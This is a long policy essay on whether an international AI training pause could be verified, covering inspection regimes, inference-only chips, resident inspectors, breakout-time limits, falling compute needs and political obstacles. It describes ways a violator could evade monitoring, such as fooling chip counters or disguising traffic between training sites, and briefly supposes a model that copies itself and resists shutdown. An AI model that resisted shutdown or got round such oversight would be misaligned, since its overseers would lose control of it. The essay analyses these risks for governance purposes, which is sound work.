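Shavit would let inspectors check a training log without reading it. At first the owner gives them only hashes of the data and weights. Later, the owner loads the files themselves onto a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns the chosen stretches of training and reports whether the run passed. If a data centre does not admit foreign inspectors, its staff could remove any storage from the sampled chips and take them to a neutral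 site.

This approach depends entirely on the shared cluster. American and Chinese officials would each need to be confident that the other side had not hidden anything in the cluster's hardware or software. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

The draft treaty relies more on rules for the inspectors. They could examine sensitive material only under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take storage devices or data away. But developers would have to submit all their training code and show their data for any monitored run. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, so an American company's methods could end up with Chinese officials. Scher and colleagues count the risk of leaks among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept it because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous.

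Simpler checks reveal much less. An inspector who confirms that a cluster has no power learns nothing about its owner's models. Scher and Thiergart also favor slowing the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which can carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that large-scale training must exchange. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and chips built only for inference would take the same idea further.

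These simpler checks suit a pause better than a licensing system. A regulator has to learn a good deal about a model to license it, but inspectors enforcing a pause only need to know that no large training run took place. Much of the exposure in the draft treaty comes from the runs it still allows between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A stricter pause could ban those too, but that would mean losing whatever useful models they would have produced.

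Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less foreign access there, although Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might find this unfair. This arrangement would also give a government an obvious place to cheat if it wanted to.

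## Proposals for inference-only chips and resident inspectors

The draft treaty is hard to enforce largely because the same chips can run chatbots or train a forbidden model. Three designs published in 2026 are meant to make enforcement easier. The first would replace the chips, the second would put inspectors inside the companies, and the third would set limits strict enough to give governments years to notice a violation.

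### Chips that cannot practically train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones.

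Holliday said inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. A chip only has to pass text forwards through the model to answer a question. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and then changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so the rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token for training and two for inference. Training also needs fast links between chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin.

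A designer could leave out the fast links, but the backward pass is harder to block on a chip its owner can program, because it consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass. The surest method is to build one model's weights into the chip so that nobody can change them. Fithian and Holliday mention this option in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper column with the economist Barry Eichengreen that also ran in English in Mint.

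Chips with one model built in already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) credits one, the Taalas HC1, with ten times the performance of a GPU, the more flexible kind of chip that Nvidia sells. The gain is limited because fixed weights do not reduce the movement of the temporary results a model produces as it works, as *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Their commercial drawback is that they go out of date when a better model appears. A pause would make that happen less often, so Eichengreen and colleagues expect the chips to become more attractive.

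Google's first AI chip, announced in 2016, was also designed for inference, and its performance per watt was 30 times that of GPUs of the time. A year later, Google revealed a successor that could train models, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Engineers who can design an inference chip can evidently design a training chip, so monitors would have to check what the factories were making.

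### Old chips and the ten-year estimate

Replacing the world's AI chips would take years. In the meantime, owners would register their training-capable chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was training on them. As production of inference-only chips grew, the training-capable ones would go out of use. The column in Mint also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could keep using training-capable chips for declared work.

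Fithian expects registration to find the vast majority of the old chips because expensive equipment leaves a paper trail. An American business that buys $10 million of computers reports them to the tax authorities because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. This is a good reason to expect companies to comply, but the incentive doesn't apply to secret government projects. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete count of the chips.

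Registration would not have to cover every chip. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A violator with 1,000 hidden chips of the same kind would need 33 to 50 years to repeat that training run. According to the column, going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the violator would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else, such as paid inference. The column accepts that inspectors might never detect someone training a small model on a single computer.

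These figures are for a training run far larger than the smallest one the draft treaty forbids. Even if the chips were no faster than H100s, training Astra would have taken roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several hundred times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Fithian's estimate is therefore a reason to think inspectors could stop the frontier from advancing, but it is little evidence that they could catch every run the treaty forbids.

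Holliday speaks of a pause of perhaps ten years, and the column refers to "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The phase-out would steadily remove the hardware a violator could use, and neither country could easily build a complete chip supply chain in secret. But better training methods would reduce the number of chips a violator needed. If that number halved each year, a run that took 100,000 chips at the start would take about 100 after ten years. A ten-year pause therefore depends on methods improving much more slowly than that, or on very few chips being outside the register.

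### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

Reinforcement learning could weaken the distinction between inference-only and training-capable chips. The model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference, and needs training-capable chips only when it learns from the results. Suppose it makes ten attempts at each task, all of the same length, and learns from the best one. By the rule of thumb, the attempts take 20 FLOP per weight per token and the learning takes six. Inference-only chips could then do 77 per cent of the work, and a violator would have to hide less than a quarter of the training-capable compute that the run would otherwise need.

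Chips with built-in weights would largely prevent this, because the model's weights change during the run and the attempts should come from a recent version. A programmable inference chip would not prevent it unless the chip accepted only approved models, which Holliday says designers could arrange. Even then, an approved model could write exercises and answers for training a different model on hidden chips.

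Existing models can also become more useful without any training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that developers were already improving results by letting models reason for longer before answering, which weakens rules aimed at the initial stage of training. Factories that make only inference chips would supply plenty of computing power for this. A pause on training would allow longer reasoning, but that may not be safe if the permitted models are already dangerous. In that case, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), inspectors would have to monitor inference as well or verify that chips run only approved models, even in small clusters. Locking the new chips to approved models would help, but the old chips would still need watching.

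### Inspectors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, a method that needs no new chips. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Under their plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

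Resident inspectors could enforce rules that can't be enforced just by counting chips. To stop a company from handing AI research over to AI, they could pick out the jobs using the most compute, ask what each was for, and limit how long AI agents work without supervision. They could also look at the data used in later stages of training and measure a model's abilities before and after those stages. A government could then allow training for medicine or safety while forbidding training that makes models better at general programming.

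Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would mostly need permission to read these records. They suggest that AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, could search them for possible violations. Outside agents seem better, since a company that wanted to cheat could tamper with its own.

Whole-lab inspection doesn't cover work done outside the inspected labs. If a government set up a secret project with its own staff and chips, the records of its commercial AI companies might show no trace of it. Choussat and Khoja reply that the big chipmakers could hand over their production and sales records. Auditors would compare these with the chips that companies declare, then check further against satellite images and electricity data. This is a reasonable answer, but whole-lab inspection would still rely on accounting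 for chips. Employees at a declared company could also discuss a better training method in person and leave no record of it.

Companies would object that foreign inspectors could steal their trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that much of this information already leaks through employees who change jobs, published research and company-wide messages, and that it would be extremely hard to stop a determined foreign government from stealing the rest. The leaks seem valuable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. The remaining gap suggests that American companies still have something to protect. Giving inspectors full access could also make cheating easier, because a rival that had learned the best methods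 would need less time to catch up after breaking the agreement.

Inspectors have begun to gain some access to AI companies in their own countries. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). OpenAI has since announced that it will allow some form of this, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*. Amodei now wants a federal law giving independent assessors the same access as employees (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). These steps would test how much an inspector can learn from inside a company, but none would admit officials from a rival country.

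### Limits set by breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach something an agreement forbids, starting from what the agreement allows. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. A proposal from September 2026 applies the idea to AI. Governments would first name a forbidden capability, such as carrying out AI research without human help or guiding someone through a biological attack. They would then limit chips and models so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to develop that capability.

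If computation were the only obstacle, the breakout time would be

*T* = *C* ÷ (*n* × *s*)

where *C* is the FLOP still needed to reach the forbidden capability, *n* is the number of chips the violator has, and *s* is the useful FLOP each chip performs per second. Suppose the forbidden model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed. To keep the breakout time at two years, the limit would have to be about 20,000 chips. If somebody then published a method that halved the computation, governments would have to cut the limit to 10,000 or accept a breakout time of one year.

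Stronger permitted models also shorten the breakout time, because a violator can start from them or use them to speed up research. Governments could compensate by allowing fewer chips or by having developers destroy the weights of their best models, which would go further than an ordinary pause.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens to this safety margin during a pause. In the main example, the leading country has stopped and its rival, six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at once. Both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so a rival that waited two years before cheating would need only 5.74 months. As this catch-up time shrinks, deterring a violation takes more monitoring. By month 18.9, with 6.89 months left for a response, the cost of monitoring equals what one of the countries gains from cooperating,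 and the agreement is no longer worth it. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8.

Gan's figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions about what each country stands to gain, but they show why an agreement that looks safe when signed may become unsafe if chip production continues. The hardwired pause would stop the number of training-capable chips from growing, though better methods would still shorten the breakout time.

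The main objection is that nobody knows how to convert AI capabilities into months. Nuclear inspectors can work out how much uranium a set of centrifuges will enrich in a year. But AI models can help build their successors, so progress may speed up as developers get closer to a dangerous capability. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Estimates can also depend heavily on a single assumption. In Gan's model, a rival needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind.

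The proposal leaves a wide margin, so that an estimate of three years could be badly wrong and governments would still have one year to respond. Thezvi reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A falling figure would show that models were improving, but not how close they were to designing a pathogen.

### What each design would require

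| Design | What inspectors must detect | Main economic cost | How soon it could start | What it assumes about the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | Factories making training-capable chips, large unregistered stocks, and training on old chips | No new training-capable chips and no stronger models | Production could stop first, while replacement chips would take longer | Both want to pause if they can verify that the other has |
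| Whole-lab inspection | Forbidden work inside companies, plus hidden projects | Little direct cost, but exposure of trade secrets | Soon after an agreement | Each admits the other's inspectors |
| Breakout time | Chips, models and methods that bring a forbidden capability closer | Depends on the limits, and could include the loss of existing models | After a count of chips and an agreed estimate | Both accept the estimate and keep revising the limits |

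The hardwired pause would let companies keep earning money from the models they have, but many have planned for much more. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many lasting years. A pause would not waste all of that money, because data centres can house inference-only chips, but the companies expected to use some of it to train better models. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that the developers of approved models could become monopolists, since nobody else could train a competitor.

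Whole-lab inspection could probably begin soonest because it uses records that companies already keep. Fithian says the verification tools for the hardwired pause still need time to become reliable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these methods for American export controls but say the same methods could also help monitor an international agreement. A government in a hurry could instead require companies to use all their compute for inference, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes as a stopgap. The two plans could then work together, with inspectors inside the companies checking compliance until inference-only chips arrived.

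All three designs work best if Washington and Beijing both want a pause. Holliday says the working paper studies only that case, though the United States could stop first for a while and try to interest China. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that refused to pause, but would find it much harder to force it to stop. Choussat and Khoja imagine the United States slowing down after a political shock at home and then offering mutual inspections. If China refused, their plan would fall back on export controls and sabotage, which might slow Chinese AI but would make China even less likely to admit inspectors. ChinaTalk's analysis finds that limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, which gives the United States some room to go first.

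The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 agreement, which provides some precedent for admitting a rival's inspectors. Those inspectors mostly counted and examined weapons, whereas inspectors in an AI company would read its research. A breakout-time agreement would probably require the most continuing cooperation. Whenever somebody found a better training method, the two governments would have to agree on how much time it saved and then tighten the limits on their own companies, and each would have reason to argue for the figure that disadvantaged it least.

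## The case that a pause could hold only for a limited time

All of these plans rely to some degree on the fact that training a forbidden model takes more chips than anyone could easily hide. That may stop being true. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could still restrain AI development today but may lose the ability before they decide to use it.

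Barnett lists fifteen developments that could remove the option of a pause and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are political and ten are technical. Barnett rates five of the technical ones as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches that need far less training compute, the creation of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help. Four more would be difficult to reverse: chips spreading too widely to track, more countries learning to make them, developers learning to train large models across many small sites, and bans on research failing. The last, chip owners fooling the monitoring equipment, is rated reversible because inspectors who no longer trusted the equipment could insist that owners switch the chips off.

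Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse. All five involve methods or models, so the critics' point about copying applies to these as well as to data.

Barnett asks governments to locate existing chips, keep the number of chipmakers small, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. Barnett does not call for an immediate halt, but wants governments to start on these measures soon. Nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, so Barnett cannot say how long they have.

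### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually state algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. At 3× a year, a training run that takes 900 chips now would take 300 next year and 100 the year after. Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60×.

The 3× figure comes from a statistical model that Anson Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's summary, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, notes that the study covers only pre-training, the initial stage of training, and so misses gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

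The highest figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used the average scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on ten tests. For each score level, Scher tracked the least training compute that had so far been enough to reach it, then drew a line through those records. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

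Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the trend. Seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B came out, a smaller Qwen3 model outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model writes much more text before it answers and costs more to run, so Alibaba achieved part of the reduction by moving computation from training to inference.

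Scher's lines range from about 2× a year at one score level to 30,000× at another. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×. One reader objected that developers of recent models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and Scher accepted this as an important limitation.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from Dwarkesh Podcast, gives a much lower figure, based on a controlled experiment. Researchers trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found that compute needs fell by 1.57× a year. Better data contributed about three times as much as better methods. The experiment avoids much of the guesswork in the other estimates, but its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's cap. Many methods help only in larger runs, and the researchers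 did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

The estimates also answer different questions. Scher measured how quickly followers match a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. During a pause, a violator trying to build something more capable than any existing model would have no stronger model to learn from, so 60× is probably too high for that case. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later guessed about 10× a year across all stages of training, with a likely range of 2× to 50×, but called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

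Suppose that a dangerous capability takes *C*₀ FLOP to reach today and that the law forbids runs above *C*₁. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it drops below the legal limit after

*t* = log(*C*₀ ÷ *C*₁) ÷ log *r* years

The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP. Its last column uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about what sixteen H100s can perform in a year at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until a year on 16 H100s is enough |
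|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 10.2 years | 13.8 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Starting from that figure adds about a year and a half at 3× and five months at 60×.

Governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single home graphics card could train a dangerous model. Better monitoring may not arrive in time. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant chip counters are at least five and a half years away. If methods improved 3× a year or faster, the compute needed for the capability in the table would fall below the cap before these counters became widespread.

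### Training across many small sites

Newer training methods let separate sites exchange results less often, so ordinary internet connections can replace the fast links that large runs normally need. A violator could use these methods to combine many clusters that are each too small to require monitoring.

By late 2026, the largest models trained this way had roughly 70 to 100 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes one with 72 billion, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, about half the draft treaty's cap and a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares the model to a good one from 2023 or 2024.

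About 20 participants trained Covenant-72B, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the draft treaty would have required each participant to register. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, a rival developer's account of training at the 100-billion-parameter scale, points out that such equipment costs about $50 an hour, too much for most people to take part.

Home computers can also train models, but slowly. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. They did 63 per cent as much training per unit of computing power as a data centre would have. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and at that pace the same machines would need more than four years to reach 10²⁴.

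Internet-based training is catching up, though. An Epoch AI analysis reported in Import AI (2026) found that these runs used 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs, but that their compute was growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI considers this technically feasible but says it would take an enormous amount of hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on the gap staying wide.

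A pause would make volunteers harder to find. Covenant and Pluralis, the company behind the 330-machine run, recruited openly, and few people would knowingly join a crime. The more serious risk is a government that owns all the sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites, and using intelligence agencies. A competent government might evade the providers by disguising the traffic.

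### Finished models are even harder to contain

*The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone can run it on a few. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so they could run a model of that size, and the draft treaty leaves a cluster that small unmonitored.

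A government also could not prove that it had deleted a model. During training, developers routinely spread copies of the weights over many chips and save earlier versions. A developer who controls the hardware could also secretly extract another copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the developer has not released the model, inspectors can at least watch the developer, although someone may have taken a copy before they arrived. Once thousands of people have downloaded the model, watching the developer does not control their copies.

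A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere and trying to shut down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. The paper defines a model as dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe itself, can substantially help build one that does, or could be modified to do either. This definition is broad, and if any existing model meets it, a pause on training alone comes too late.

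### Whether a pause would slow algorithmic progress

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption in the table above that methods keep improving at the same rate during a pause. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated Ho's estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with modern techniques removed and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most techniques reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Even after including estimates from other research, the total efficiency gain for small training runs was less than 100-fold.

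Much of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that matter more in larger runs. The biggest was the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the runs got larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an early Transformer had about a 350-fold advantage at the scale typical of notable models in 2023.

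If this pattern holds, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Researchers would gain less from each improvement and might overlook the best ones, which can look unimpressive in small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, also found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

This evidence is less reassuring about the draft treaty than it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million weights, and Ho notes that they extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude. Their 2023 scale is also only 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, far below the treaty's cap of 10²⁴, so a violator could get the gains they describe without exceeding the cap. The cap would mainly hold back discoveries that help only in runs above it.

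*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible reason why past progress favoured large runs: developers were building ever larger ones and looked for methods that suited them. Under a cap, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit small runs.

Violators outside the leading companies would also start at a disadvantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry have brought only a 7.5-fold gain. A university group would therefore lack some of the best methods, but a government could order its own leading company to hand them over. Even if the methods stay secret, the disadvantage may not last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models competition between large and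 small developers and concludes that the small ones eventually catch up unless shared progress stops completely.

A ban on research could slow progress more directly, by removing people and money. If research effort fell to 10 per cent of its former level, the upper end of Scher's guess for a criminal ban, and progress slowed in proportion, a rate of 10× a year would become about 1.26×. The hundredfold fall that takes two years in the table would then take 20. Progress would probably slow less than that, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work and those who remained could concentrate on the best ideas. Even so, the size of the cut in research may matter more than whether the current rate is 3× or 10×.

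### Banning some AI research

A limit on chips would not by itself reduce research that much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the hardware that researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Even the Transformer, which gained more from scale than any other improvement in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, was developed on a single machine with eight older chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat all of that training in under two hours.

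Published papers understate the compute needed to develop an innovation because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. The compute behind new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to notice. But researchers under a compute cap would probably learn to manage with less, and Barnett concludes that caps would have to be combined with other measures, such as laws.

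Scher has catalogued 28 mechanisms for verifying that researchers are obeying such laws. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, and most of those depend on people. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers and search their premises. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows inspectors to interview staff and lets countries demand inspections at short notice, though no country has ever demanded one. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that others might notice if a government recruited many of the best for a secret programme.

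Another twelve mechanisms apply to known AI organisations. Several resemble whole-lab inspection, but AI tools could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Inspectors could also test new models, since an unexplained improvement would suggest a violation.

Five more mechanisms concern the use of declared chips. Under the most valuable one, inspectors would check every monitored training run for methods that were unknown before the pause. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but using it on a large declared cluster would expose the laboratory. The last three mechanisms aim to prevent the development or spread of AI systems that can do research, and the spread of today's methods and data.

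Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Scher also leaves open which research to ban. This is a serious gap because inspectors need a clear rule, and the same training technique may help a medical model as much as a general one.

### When AI does the research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that examined their case, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research by 2028, and that the research organisation METR forecasts that AI will automate more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent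 tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

Fully automating AI research would remove much of what makes a research ban enforceable. A secret project now needs chips and experts, who can defect, talk or refuse to join. Once research is automated, it would need only chips, according to Scher. The threat of prison would not reduce the number of AI researchers, because a violator could run more copies of the model doing the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such systems could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without more chips, although the time needed for experiments and training would slow them down.

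AI systems do research through inference, so a pause on training alone would permit it. Developers already screen requests for other forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every relevant chip would be much harder. However, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

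### The cost to scientific freedom

Several of the 28 mechanisms would change how scientists work. Researchers in sensitive areas might have to register their plans before starting and submit their results for review before publishing. American law already classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default and lets the government block publication of some patent applications. But computer scientists are used to sharing papers and code openly, and court rulings on encryption software suggest that an American ban on publishing AI methods would face a constitutional challenge.

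If half of all useful innovations need only a few chips, an effective ban would also have to cover universities and perhaps hobbyists. Scher warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could harm permitted research by applying the rules badly. These risks are small for whistleblower programmes and much greater for monitoring software on researchers' computers.

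The Institute for Progress proposes a less restrictive approach, setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies that cross them to move staff and chips into safety work or new applications. It argues that a broader slowdown could delay economic growth and new medical treatments. This approach would leave most academic research unrestricted, but it would also allow the half of algorithmic progress that needs less compute to continue, and a compute threshold would keep becoming less effective.

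## The case that the obstacle is political

Some supporters and some opponents of a pause think better inspections and chip counters would change little. The supporters believe governments could already check compliance with a pause well enough and lack only the will. The opponents believe rival powers will never accept the inspections or the loss of advantage, and that making them comply would take intolerable surveillance or force.

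### Whether each side would stop if the other did

A simple game shows where the two camps disagree. In it, two countries each choose whether to stop or race, and one of them ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Result | A country that mainly fears losing control of AI | A country that mainly wants to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
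| It stops alone | 1 | 1 |

Treat the ranks as scores, and let *p* be the probability that the rival has stopped. For the fearful country, stopping is the better choice when

4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > ½. Inspections help because they can raise *p*. The ambitious country scores one point more by racing whatever its rival does, so inspections alone would not stop it. It would also have to expect a penalty. Game theorists call this second situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

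### The argument that only will is missing

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, cites this in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as a reason for governments to step in, since the companies show no sign of stopping by themselves. He argues that no country gains from losing control of its own military systems, and that rivals have reached agreements before. They signed a nuclear arms treaty during the Cold War and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s.

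A detailed plan for a US-Chinese pause also exists. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, would stop frontier development for a couple of years while companies kept building data centres and using existing models. A Semafor columnist found some of its measures against cheating far-fetched, but was more doubtful that politicians would provide the brave global leadership it needs.

The best evidence for this camp is how quickly politics can change. President Trump went from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of AI models within one summer, whereas tamper-resistant chip counters are years away. A poll published in December by Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. But Hunt's precedents took a long time. Anthropic points out that building the equipment and trust for earlier arms control regimes took decades, and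 doubts there will be that much time with AI.

### The argument that rivals would never accept it

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American power did far more than the nuclear treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most US allies stopped short of building a bomb because they believed the United States would defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Koreans and Japanese are now discussing the bomb because of similar doubts. The treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan. Countries that complied with an AI treaty would therefore need a protector, and the essay says Washington cannot offer the right guarantees. It adds that cyberattacks are already constant, so no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools and trust someone else to punish an attacker.

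This history is mostly about smaller countries deciding whether to build a first bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals although neither protected the other, so an agreement between the United States and China could rest on shared fear rather than protection. A pause would also let every government keep its present cyber tools and deny it only better ones. Where the argument does apply, the United States might win over its allies by offering them protection and the use of its AI if they agreed not to train their own.

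Surveillance is a more serious problem because a pause would need more of it every year. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s exempts almost every household today. If training methods improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and a fifth of a chip after four to give the same protection. A fifth of a chip is within the range of a home computer, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary people's machines or accept that they could miss a violation. Enforcing a research ban would also involve the monitoring software that Scher warns governments could misuse.

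Force, the draft's last resort, requires little surveillance of the public, but using it against a nuclear power would risk the kind of catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent.

For a short pause, supporters can answer the surveillance objection by noting that counting chips in large data centres does not involve reading anyone's messages. That answer works for perhaps two or three years at a threefold rate of improvement. It is much weaker for the decade-long hardwired pause, unless a research ban slows the improvement, but such a ban requires the surveillance that critics object to.

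### Public calls for restraint

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading company paused in response. Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, had founded an AI company, xAI, that same month, and it released its first chatbot in November. Google and Anthropic also released stronger models by the end of the year.

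Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reason not to want that pause, but it doesn't explain whether anyone could have enforced it, and nobody tried to find out.

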